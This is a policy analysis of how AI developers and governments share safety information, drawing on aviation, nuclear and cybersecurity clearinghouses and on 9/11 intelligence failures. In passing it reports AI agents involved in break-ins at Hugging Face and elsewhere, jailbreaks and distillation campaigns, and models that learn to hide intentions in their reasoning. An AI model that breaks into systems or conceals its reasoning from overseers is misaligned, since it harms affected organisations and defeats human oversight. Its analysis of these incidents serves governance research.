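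It also matters who learns of a weakness first. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it might prefer to leave some weaknesses unfixed. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these. There is no public evidence that it did, and it has called for a faster switch, which would fix them. But under the rules it was reportedly considering, a developer that found the next weakness would have to tell the NSA before anyone else, and some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

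## Central bodies that collect and pass on risk information

Airlines, nuclear plants and banks send many of their warnings to central bodies that exist largely to pass them on. Such a body collects safety information from many organizations, checks it, removes or combines details, and sends the result to those who can use it. Standards bodies write rules and regulators enforce them, but neither has to tell one company what another has found. Some 2026 plans combine these jobs, so it is easy to overestimate how much information they would spread. The NSA is an awkward place to collect AI developers' findings because it also breaks codes.

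### What a center adds and what it costs

Companies that share information directly need a link between every pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links for *n* companies. Six companies need 15 direct links but only six if each deals with a center, while twenty companies need 190 direct links but only 20 with a center. Six companies can manage without a center, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum cover all 15 pairs with one agreement. A group that also included startups, cloud providers and several governments would probably need a center.

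A center can also hide who sent a warning. It learns the sender's name, asks any questions it has, and passes on only a description of the flaw. This works much better in a large group than in one as small as the Frontier Model Forum.

The third advantage is that a center can see patterns that no member can. Suppose each of six developers investigates any customer network that sends it more than 1,000 suspicious requests a day, and an attacker sends 300 to each. None of them investigates, but a center that adds up their figures sees 1,800.

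The same concentration makes a leak more damaging. Someone who breaks into a center may learn about every member's unrepaired flaws, rather than the single flaw they would learn about by intercepting a message from Anthropic to Google. In January 2024 intruders got into a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' assessments of their own weak points, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A center can limit the damage by deleting information it no longer needs.

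Members may also capture the center, especially if they pay for it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluators with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated. A captured information center would be harder to spot than a captured rating agency, because its board could define reportable events so narrowly that members rarely had to report anything embarrassing.

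Finally, a center adds delay because its staff need time to check each report and remove names. A two-week delay may not matter for a study of how monitoring fails, but it is far too long for a jailbreak that attackers are already using. For urgent flaws, a developer would do better to contact its rivals directly and send the center a copy of the report.

### How three other industries do it

| | Aviation: ASRS and ASIAS | Nuclear power: INPO | Cybersecurity: ISACs |
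|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew; airlines send flight data | Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant | Security staff at member organizations |
| Who sees what | The public sees anonymous reports; airlines see how they compare with the industry | Operators see accounts of events; their chief executives see one another's ratings | Members see what the sender's label permits |
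| What protects the submitter | Anonymity, and a waiver of penalties for most unintentional violations | Confidentiality, which a federal appeals court upheld in 1992 against a public records request | Anonymity, membership contracts and the 2015 cybersecurity act |
| Why members take part | Protection from penalties, and useful warnings | Insurance, pressure from peers and fear of the regulator | Earlier warning of attacks |

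On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had told its own pilots about the danger, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

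The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Each pilot's report comes with a strip bearing the pilot's name and phone number. NASA's analysts can call with questions, and they then return the strip and keep no record of the name. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and put anonymous reports in a public database. If the FAA later pursues a violation the pilot reported, the pilot can use the strip to avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and met a few other conditions.

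Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight-recorder data and staff reports in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the non-profit MITRE runs for the FAA. An airline can compare its rate of poorly aligned landings with the industry's, but can't look up a named competitor's. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

In the late 1990s, a joint team of airlines, manufacturers and government set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% within ten years, and it reported a cut of 83%. Most of that improvement came before ASIAS existed, and better equipment and training contributed a lot. The figure is therefore better evidence for cooperation between airlines and government in general than for pooling data.

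Pooled data is also useless if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in roughly the previous three years when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other at that airport. The FAA had this data but had not recognized the danger.

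### What AI could take from aviation

Individuals, rather than companies, submit reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Under a similar system for AI, someone on the OpenAI team that noticed agents' messages to each other before the Hugging Face break-in could have described them to an outside analyst without first persuading a manager that they mattered. If an engineer at Google had reported something similar, the analyst could have warned both companies. Engineers would need legal protection to make these reports, because their contracts normally forbid them from telling outsiders about unreleased models.

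The waiver is harder to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can take away their licenses. AI engineers have no license to lose and their employers face few penalties for near misses, so a government has little to offer in return for a report. Once laws such as California's SB 53 carry a real risk of fines, a state could offer to reduce the fine for a company that had promptly reported the early warning signs.

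AI reports are also harder to anonymize. Any of thousands of pilots could have reported a confusing runway sign, but a description of an unusual training method may identify the laboratory that uses it. NASA's analysts can usually remove a name without losing the lesson, while an AI center would sometimes have to choose between protecting the source and sharing the lesson.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

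The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 also followed a warning that did not reach the plant's operators. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to send new instructions to its customers, but it had not done so by the time the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

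The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Plants send INPO accounts of equipment failures and errors, and its staff pick out the important ones and tell every operator what to do about them. Teams that include experts from other companies also inspect each plant about every two years and give it a rating. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its rating. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

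In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the typical number was zero. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to INPO. INPO also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the commission had caught.

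INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator. For years, INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. But after the commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, a harsh letter from INPO's president helped force out the company's top executives. In his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed much of its authority to the threat of government action.

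AI developers share the fear behind Rees's title, that a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, but they lack INPO's other advantages. Most American power companies in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost no customers by helping one another. No insurer has comparable influence over AI developers, and no federal regulator can shut down a laboratory for poor safety. Inspectors from another power company could also learn little that would hurt a plant's business, while an OpenAI inspector who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own inspectors.

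### Cyber information-sharing centers

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) began with a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged industries such as banking and energy to set them up. Members send in details of attacks, and the center's analysts check them, remove the victim's name if asked, and pass them on. Each item has a color label that shows how far recipients may share it. Red means they may not share it, amber means they may tell colleagues who need to know, green means they may share it with the wider community, and clear means they may share it with anyone.

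The evidence that these bodies work is mostly anecdotal. When attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the first banks hit shared technical details through the financial ISAC, which helped others prepare. Nobody has measured how much damage this prevented. The evidence of how a sharing system can fail is better. CISA runs a separate automated exchange for signs of cyberattacks, and a government watchdog reported in 2024 that the number shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This happened mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. An AI center with half a dozen members would be at least as vulnerable to losing one of them.

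Government funding can disappear as well. The ISAC for state and local governments lost its federal grant in 2025 and began charging for membership. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which these governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems. The trial links an existing ISAC to a frontier developer, but OpenAI is providing a product through it rather than sharing what it knows about its own models' flaws.

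AI developers could copy ISACs most easily for sharing threat information, such as reports of distillation campaigns. The color labels ISACs use to show how widely information may be shared do not make a developer more willing to report deception in its own model. Aviation's confidential reporting and INPO's inspections of nuclear plants are better examples to follow for that kind of information.

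### The planned standards authority

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

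The White House considered a version of this but did not adopt it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without government oversight, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

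*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how companies should keep their existing voluntary promises. The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached all the candidates.

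The incident rules could make reports from different developers comparable, which they currently aren't. But none of the published accounts says who would receive the reports. If developers reported only to the authority and it kept the reports confidential, OpenAI would learn no more about Google's accidents than it does now. The authority would work as an information center only if its rules also required it to tell the other developers what had gone wrong, as INPO does.

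The authority's relation to CAISI is also unsettled. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want the authority to run additional ones. More tests could catch more problems, but a developer would then have two bodies to satisfy, and each might hold findings that the other needed. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to the authority, already advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He could help connect the two bodies, but his appointment would also strengthen the impression that a small circle oversees itself.

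The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not announced a launch by early December. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, a developer could leave the authority if it disliked a decision.

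### An AI information-sharing center

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 separately proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would share information about AI-related security threats, including attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, among operators of critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Developers might contribute, but the plan did not require them to share anything with one another.

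There is no sign that the center had opened by early December 2026. The White House set up an AI task force in the fall, and it adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force did not include CISA, the part of Homeland Security that already works with infrastructure operators. Experts said that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with those operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

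On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). By then the 2015 cybersecurity act was again close to expiring, and its expiry would make it harder for a new center to recruit members.

Rebecca Hersman (2026), who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, calls for an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In other fields, fusion centers bring together analysts from several agencies to combine what they know. An AI center could help the government connect a developer's warning with intelligence about a foreign group, but much of the result would probably be classified, so most developers' safety staff couldn't read it.

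### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these plans already in operation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business was formerly xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models' abilities and behavior, staff with enough authority to enforce them, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

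The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
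| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these commitments requires a company to share any information with another company. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the commitments don't set a deadline for finishing the audits or require that they be published.

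The auditors could still spread some information indirectly, as Irregular did when it warned several developers of the fault in its tests. An auditor that works for both Google and Meta might notice that they share a weakness. But audit contracts usually forbid telling one client about another, so the companies would first have to let the auditor pass on an anonymous warning. They could write this permission into the minimum standards due in January.

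The task force might also become an informal center for sharing risk information, since it brings rivals together with officials. At the December 3 meeting, the companies and officials discussed the recent discoveries in cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders don't know whether Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX learned more there than was made public. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, had not signed the accord and did not attend.

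### Who gets to write the rules

Smaller developers object that the leading companies will design these bodies to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but argued that the real dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with these companies and has an interest in sparing his own business the costs of such bodies, but the founders of the standards authority also have an interest in how it is designed.

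The objection is especially strong for open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. According to 李, the standards authority is not expected to assess most of them, or Meta, in its first round. That would save them some money at first, but they could become subject to the standards once their models pass a capability threshold that the authority would set. They might then have to follow rules that their competitors had written without them. For example, a rule requiring developers to monitor users for misuse would be routine for OpenAI but impossible for a company whose customers run the model on their own computers.

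OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, defended the three companies' cooperation on September 15. He cited the airline industry as a precedent and said companies had often helped each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Hassabis had already defended industry funding on the practical grounds that the body would need top technical staff and a great deal of computing power. A capability threshold also gives small companies some protection, since most of their models would fall below it.

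These replies explain why the largest developers should cooperate and pay, but not why they should control the rules. The airline precedent partly supports Gomez. NASA accepts reports from pilots at any airline, and government officials help govern ASIAS. The standards authority, by contrast, would begin with three companies and no government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that developers pay for shared testing equipment, but that only people who receive no money from the industry define what counts as safe.

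A center also has good reasons not to send everything to everyone. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and American developers accuse several of these companies of distillation. A list of the clues that reveal a distillation campaign would help the accused companies hide the next one. A center could use labels like those of an ISAC to limit who receives what. It could send every developer the test for a new jailbreak, but send details of suspicious accounts only to members that run a service and can search it for those accounts.

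Open-weight developers need some warnings sooner than their larger rivals do, because they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. They have to learn of a flaw before release, when their models may not yet have met any threshold for joining a central body.

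## Is knowledge of AI risk stovepiped between organizations?

A central body that passes on warnings is worth its cost only if warnings now fail to reach people who would act on them. To call knowledge of AI risk stovepiped is to claim that this happens often. In any particular case, the claim is true if:

1. one organization has the information,
2. another organization could use it,
3. the information doesn't reach the other organization in time, and
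4. it would have changed a decision there.

More sharing won't help if one of these conditions is missing. Anthropic could not have warned anyone about its January 2026 incident before discovering it, so it needed better monitoring. Nor would more sharing help a developer that reads a warning about a jailbreak and ignores it, because that developer already has the information.

It is hardest to show that the information would have changed a decision. A dated memo can prove who knew what, and email records can prove that nobody passed it on, but what the recipient would have done with it is a guess. Hindsight makes that guess look easy, even though the information was one signal among many before the event. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear".

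Recipients also react differently to the same news. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests, but UK AISI went ahead with its own. Looking at only one of these organizations could therefore mislead someone about whether such warnings change decisions.

A warning can also change a company's decision without preventing a disaster. The company may search its records and find nothing, or find the problem too late. It still needed the warning to decide to search.

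### Grading the evidence

The table applies the four conditions to each kind of safety information.

- "Strong" means that public evidence supports all four.
- "Moderate" means that information arrived late or not at all, and it is plausible but unproven that it would have changed a decision.
- "Weak" means that the information mostly gets through, or that there is little sign it would have mattered.
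- "Secret" means that too little is public to judge.

| | Developer to developer | Developer to government | Government to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Secret: Frontier Model Forum members don't reveal which flaws they exchange | Secret: outsiders don't know whether developers hand over their own failed tests | Weak: CAISI reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
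| Threats | Strong: copiers spread their requests so that no company saw the whole campaign | Moderate: OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account but did not tell the police | Secret: intelligence on attackers is often classified |
| Capabilities of concern | Weak: rivals learn of most abilities at release and have nothing to patch | Secret: outsiders can't tell what officials hear about models in internal use | Secret: the US government's hacking benchmarks are classified |
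| Incidents | Moderate: Google kept quiet for weeks about Gemini's three break-ins | Moderate: OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Services Australia of a breach | Weak: UK AISI published its own incidents about a week after they happened |
| Protective methods | Weak: developers publish many defenses that rivals are slow to adopt | Weak: no known official decision turned on a method that a developer withheld | Weak: the NSA published advice on which encryption to replace |

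The case is strongest for threats that several developers each see only part of. Companies normally ban accounts once they recognize distillation, so a clue from a rival would probably have led to earlier bans. OpenAI's tip about political posts in Kenya did lead to earlier bans at Anthropic. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it is less certain what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them.

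The grade for incidents that governments know about could get worse. If one company confidentially reported to California a fault that several companies shared, the others would not see the report, so the law itself would have stovepiped the information.

Secrecy prevents a judgment in five of the 15 cells. For example, because the Frontier Model Forum is silent, outsiders can't tell whether its members exchange every serious jailbreak or hardly any. Thorsten Holz made a similar complaint after the summer's breaches. He wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?* in *Science* that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, and that nobody outside the companies could have discovered what had happened. The second point is true of near misses that never touch an outsider's computer, but he overstated it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it heard from OpenAI,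 and outside researchers uncovered the attack on RubyGems.

### Safety research that stays inside

The "weak" grade for protective methods depends on how much developers leave unpublished. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of three developers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both can be right, because French-Owen mainly meant practical work on problems such as hate speech, bioweapons and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). But Steven Adler, also a former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that his experience might not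 be typical.

The essay summarizes a Financial Times report that managers at Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. A rival could release a new model during those six months without having seen the research. A lead researcher at Anthropic said staff there are "generally very free to publish things", though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

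The essay attributes most of the unpublished work to ordinary reasons. Good papers take time, and small engineering improvements often don't seem worth writing up. Some results could also help attackers or make rival models more capable. But a company might also withhold work for less defensible reasons, which the essay calls "safety hoarding". It might want customers to see it as the only safe developer, or want a head start if lawmakers tighten the rules. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because people would ask why it wasn't using it. Nobody would then benefit from the discovery.

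The best evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge comes from the self-driving car industry. Researchers who interviewed people in that industry found that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". The essay's evidence about AI developers is only anecdotal, as its author acknowledges.

### What developers promise to disclose

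Even if developers published everything, their rivals might not use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%. All these policies were public, so lack of information can't explain the difference between 18% and 54%. However, the scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

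The companies also differed in what they promised to tell outsiders. Anthropic committed to notifying an authority if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to inform governments, and only if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI did not commit to alerting others if a model reached the highest level in its policy. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

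It is harder to check whether companies keep such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the 2023 commitments and treats sharing with other companies and sharing with governments as separate promises. It counts a developer as sharing with other companies only if the developer gives them information beyond what it makes public. This test is sensible because rivals can already read a public system card, but outsiders can rarely see private exchanges.

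Outsiders can see least of the models that developers use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that companies increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. It proposes that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to companies developing powerful models in secret and announcing them only at release. METR also considers private testing by a few chosen organizations too narrow, although it does such testing itself.

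*The Closing Window* (2026) describes the worst case for governments, in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. This is not known to have happened. The paper calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computer hardware, and for protection of employees who speak out. In the cryptography case, the NSA learned of the developers' progress months before the public did, but only because the companies chose to tell it.

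### How knowledge spreads anyway

Information also spreads when people change jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to work on the same problem. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. People who move can't lawfully take confidential documents or trade secrets, but they bring their experience of which approaches tend to fail, something companies seldom publish. Staff also move into government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist.

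According to a former OpenAI employee cited in the closed-door essay, breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help developers near one another. This is one anecdote, but it is plausible. A company far from San Francisco and London would probably hear less. Gossip and job changes are also too slow to warn developers about a jailbreak that attackers are already using, though they may be fast enough to spread a general method of training or testing.

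Senior staff of rival companies may talk more than outsiders realize. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei publicly called in September 2026 for cooperation on testing and auditing.

Published findings are available to all developers, including those with no contacts at other companies. In 2025 OpenAI warned that penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them. Researchers from several organizations soon published a joint warning on the subject. A competitor could use this advice when training its next model without a private agreement.

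Shared contractors can pass on more specific information, as Irregular did when it told several developers about the fault in its tests. They can do this only while every client trusts them. In June 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several developers, and OpenAI then said it was winding down its work with the firm.

### The comparison with September 11

American intelligence agencies traditionally gave secrets only to people who had a security clearance and could show a "need to know". The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* objects that this rule assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The commission wanted a "need-to-share" culture instead. It noted that employees faced penalties for sharing too much but none for withholding information, and got few rewards for sharing.

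Its best example concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March its Bangkok station reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not tell the FBI or put either man on a watchlist. The NSA had records that would have helped identify Hazmi, but waited for someone to ask. Both men lived openly in San Diego under their real names.

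This case clearly meets the first three conditions, and the FBI would probably have looked for the men if it had known. But the 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, because al-Qaeda replaced operatives who couldn't enter the country and neither man was a pilot. If the FBI had patiently followed the two men, it might have discovered the larger plot. The commission called these "difficult what-ifs" even though it could demand secret documents and knew how the plot ended, and anyone who investigates a missed warning between AI developers will have much less information.

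The commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, about half of which were failures to pass on information. In most of the others, an agency had the information but did not see its importance or connect it with something else it knew. Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* counts 23 missed opportunities, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and traces them to how the agencies were organized. News could even travel faster between agencies than within one. The head of the CIA learned of the FBI's arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, weeks before the FBI's own counterterrorism chief did. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI similarly failed to connect what its own teams knew.

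In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the failure to share information before the September 11 attacks on 1995 Justice Department memos that separated intelligence from law enforcement. The 9/11 Commission's staff called this an erroneous oversimplification in a study that was later declassified, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The commission found that some information went unshared because officials had misunderstood the law. AI developers could misunderstand antitrust law in the same way. Changing a law won't help much if people believe it forbids more than it does, so antitrust regulators have a reason to publish clear guidance.

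### What improved, and what leaked

Congress removed most of the legal barriers and gave a new director of national intelligence the authority to make agencies share. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, from June 2011, describes uneven results. Officials credited better sharing with stopping several attacks and helping to find Osama bin Laden. But agencies still faced obstacles to sharing before the Fort Hood shooting and the attempted Christmas bombing of an airliner, both in 2009.

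The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put terrorism information sharing on its list of high-risk problems in January 2005, according to *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information*. GAO took it off the list in 2017, citing significant progress, when agencies had met 13 of their 16 priority objectives. But GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2023) reports that the program manager position then stood empty, so nobody had assessed how much work remained on the other three.

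Wider access also made large leaks easier. From 2006 the State Department shared its diplomatic cables with military and intelligence agencies. The cables were accessible through a Pentagon network with 400,000 to 500,000 users, according to Takai and Ferguson's *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011). An army private, Chelsea Manning, copied about 260,000 cables, which WikiLeaks began publishing in 2010. In the Wall Street Journal article *How to Prevent the Next WikiLeaks Dump*, the senators who wrote the 2004 intelligence reform law acknowledge that sharing made the leak possible and that most of the cables had nothing to do with Manning's duties.

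Pentagon official Thomas Ferguson told the Senate, "We took a risk," according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011). The Pentagon soon stopped about 88% of the network's computers from copying files to discs and drives, and began issuing smart cards to track who opened what, but it did not go back to the old system. Collins (2011), in *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins*, blamed an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" and warned against a "knee-jerk retreat" from sharing.

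Leaks continued despite better controls. In 2023 prosecutors charged Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, over secret documents that had appeared on the chat platform Discord. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and tightened its need-to-know rules (Nextgov, 2023, *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations*). Investigators put much of the blame on unit members who had deliberately not reported their concerns (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*).

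If every safety employee at six AI companies could search all the companies' jailbreaks, one careless or disloyal person could expose the whole collection. The commission had suggested writing each report with its content separate from its sources and methods, then sharing the content widely and recording who asked for more. A developer could likewise send rivals the prompts they need to test their filters, and release details of its own filter only on request.

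### Rivals with owners

AI developers differ from the CIA and the FBI in who can require them to share information. The two agencies belong to one government, and Congress and the president could change their rules. AI developers are competing companies, and sharing can drive away customers or help someone sue them. Current laws can require them to report some incidents to officials, but no authority can order them to warn one another. Duball describes the White House Accord of September 2026 as a continuation of self-regulation.

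The two cases also differ in whether an organization could get the information on its own. The CIA's knowledge of Mihdhar came from a foreign operation that the FBI could not have repeated, so the FBI depended on the CIA to share it. A developer can often find a weakness in its own model by testing it, even if a rival found the same weakness first, so late sharing often leads to lost time and duplicated work. Distributed threats are the exception, because no developer can inspect another's accounts.

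### Widely known and still unaddressed

Another explanation of the danger is that the main risks of AI are already well known, but the will or the power to act on them is missing. The 9/11 Commission's report lends this some support. In its summary, the commission calls the attacks "a shock, not a surprise". By September 2001 the government, the press and the public had all received clear warning that Islamist terrorists wanted to kill large numbers of Americans. The commission thought labels such as "information sharing" described "the symptoms, not the disease", because nobody was in charge of following each case through.

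Even a direct order could get lost. In December 1998 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, wrote in a memo, "We are at war", but only a handful of people received it. The head of the NSA thought it was meant for the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else.

Much about AI fits this explanation. Developers publicly discuss jailbreaks, deceptive models and the pressure to race. FAR.AI's work suggested that some are also slow to adopt defenses that others already use. Governments know that companies can refuse voluntary testing, and most have not changed this.

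For some risks, nobody has the missing knowledge. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against losing control of an AI system were the weakest part of companies' plans for reducing risk, and that companies mostly described open research questions. Pooling what developers know would not produce a solution that none of them has, but it might keep them from repeating each other's failed experiments.

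But general awareness can't replace specific information. An engineer who knows that jailbreaks exist still doesn't know which prompt to block. Specific information can also move people to act. In December 1999, after Jordan arrested a group of al-Qaeda plotters and an American customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, warnings reached local police and airport managers who normally saw none. The 9/11 Commission thought this shared knowledge did at least as much to put the country on alert as worries about Y2K computer failures. The alert faded within weeks. The AI developers' run of disclosures in the summer of 2026 also followed a publicized case.

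Developers could help settle which explanation fits better by recording when they receive each warning and when they act on it. If most of the delay comes before the warning arrives, they need better channels. If they receive warnings promptly but take months to act on them, another forum or information center won't help much.
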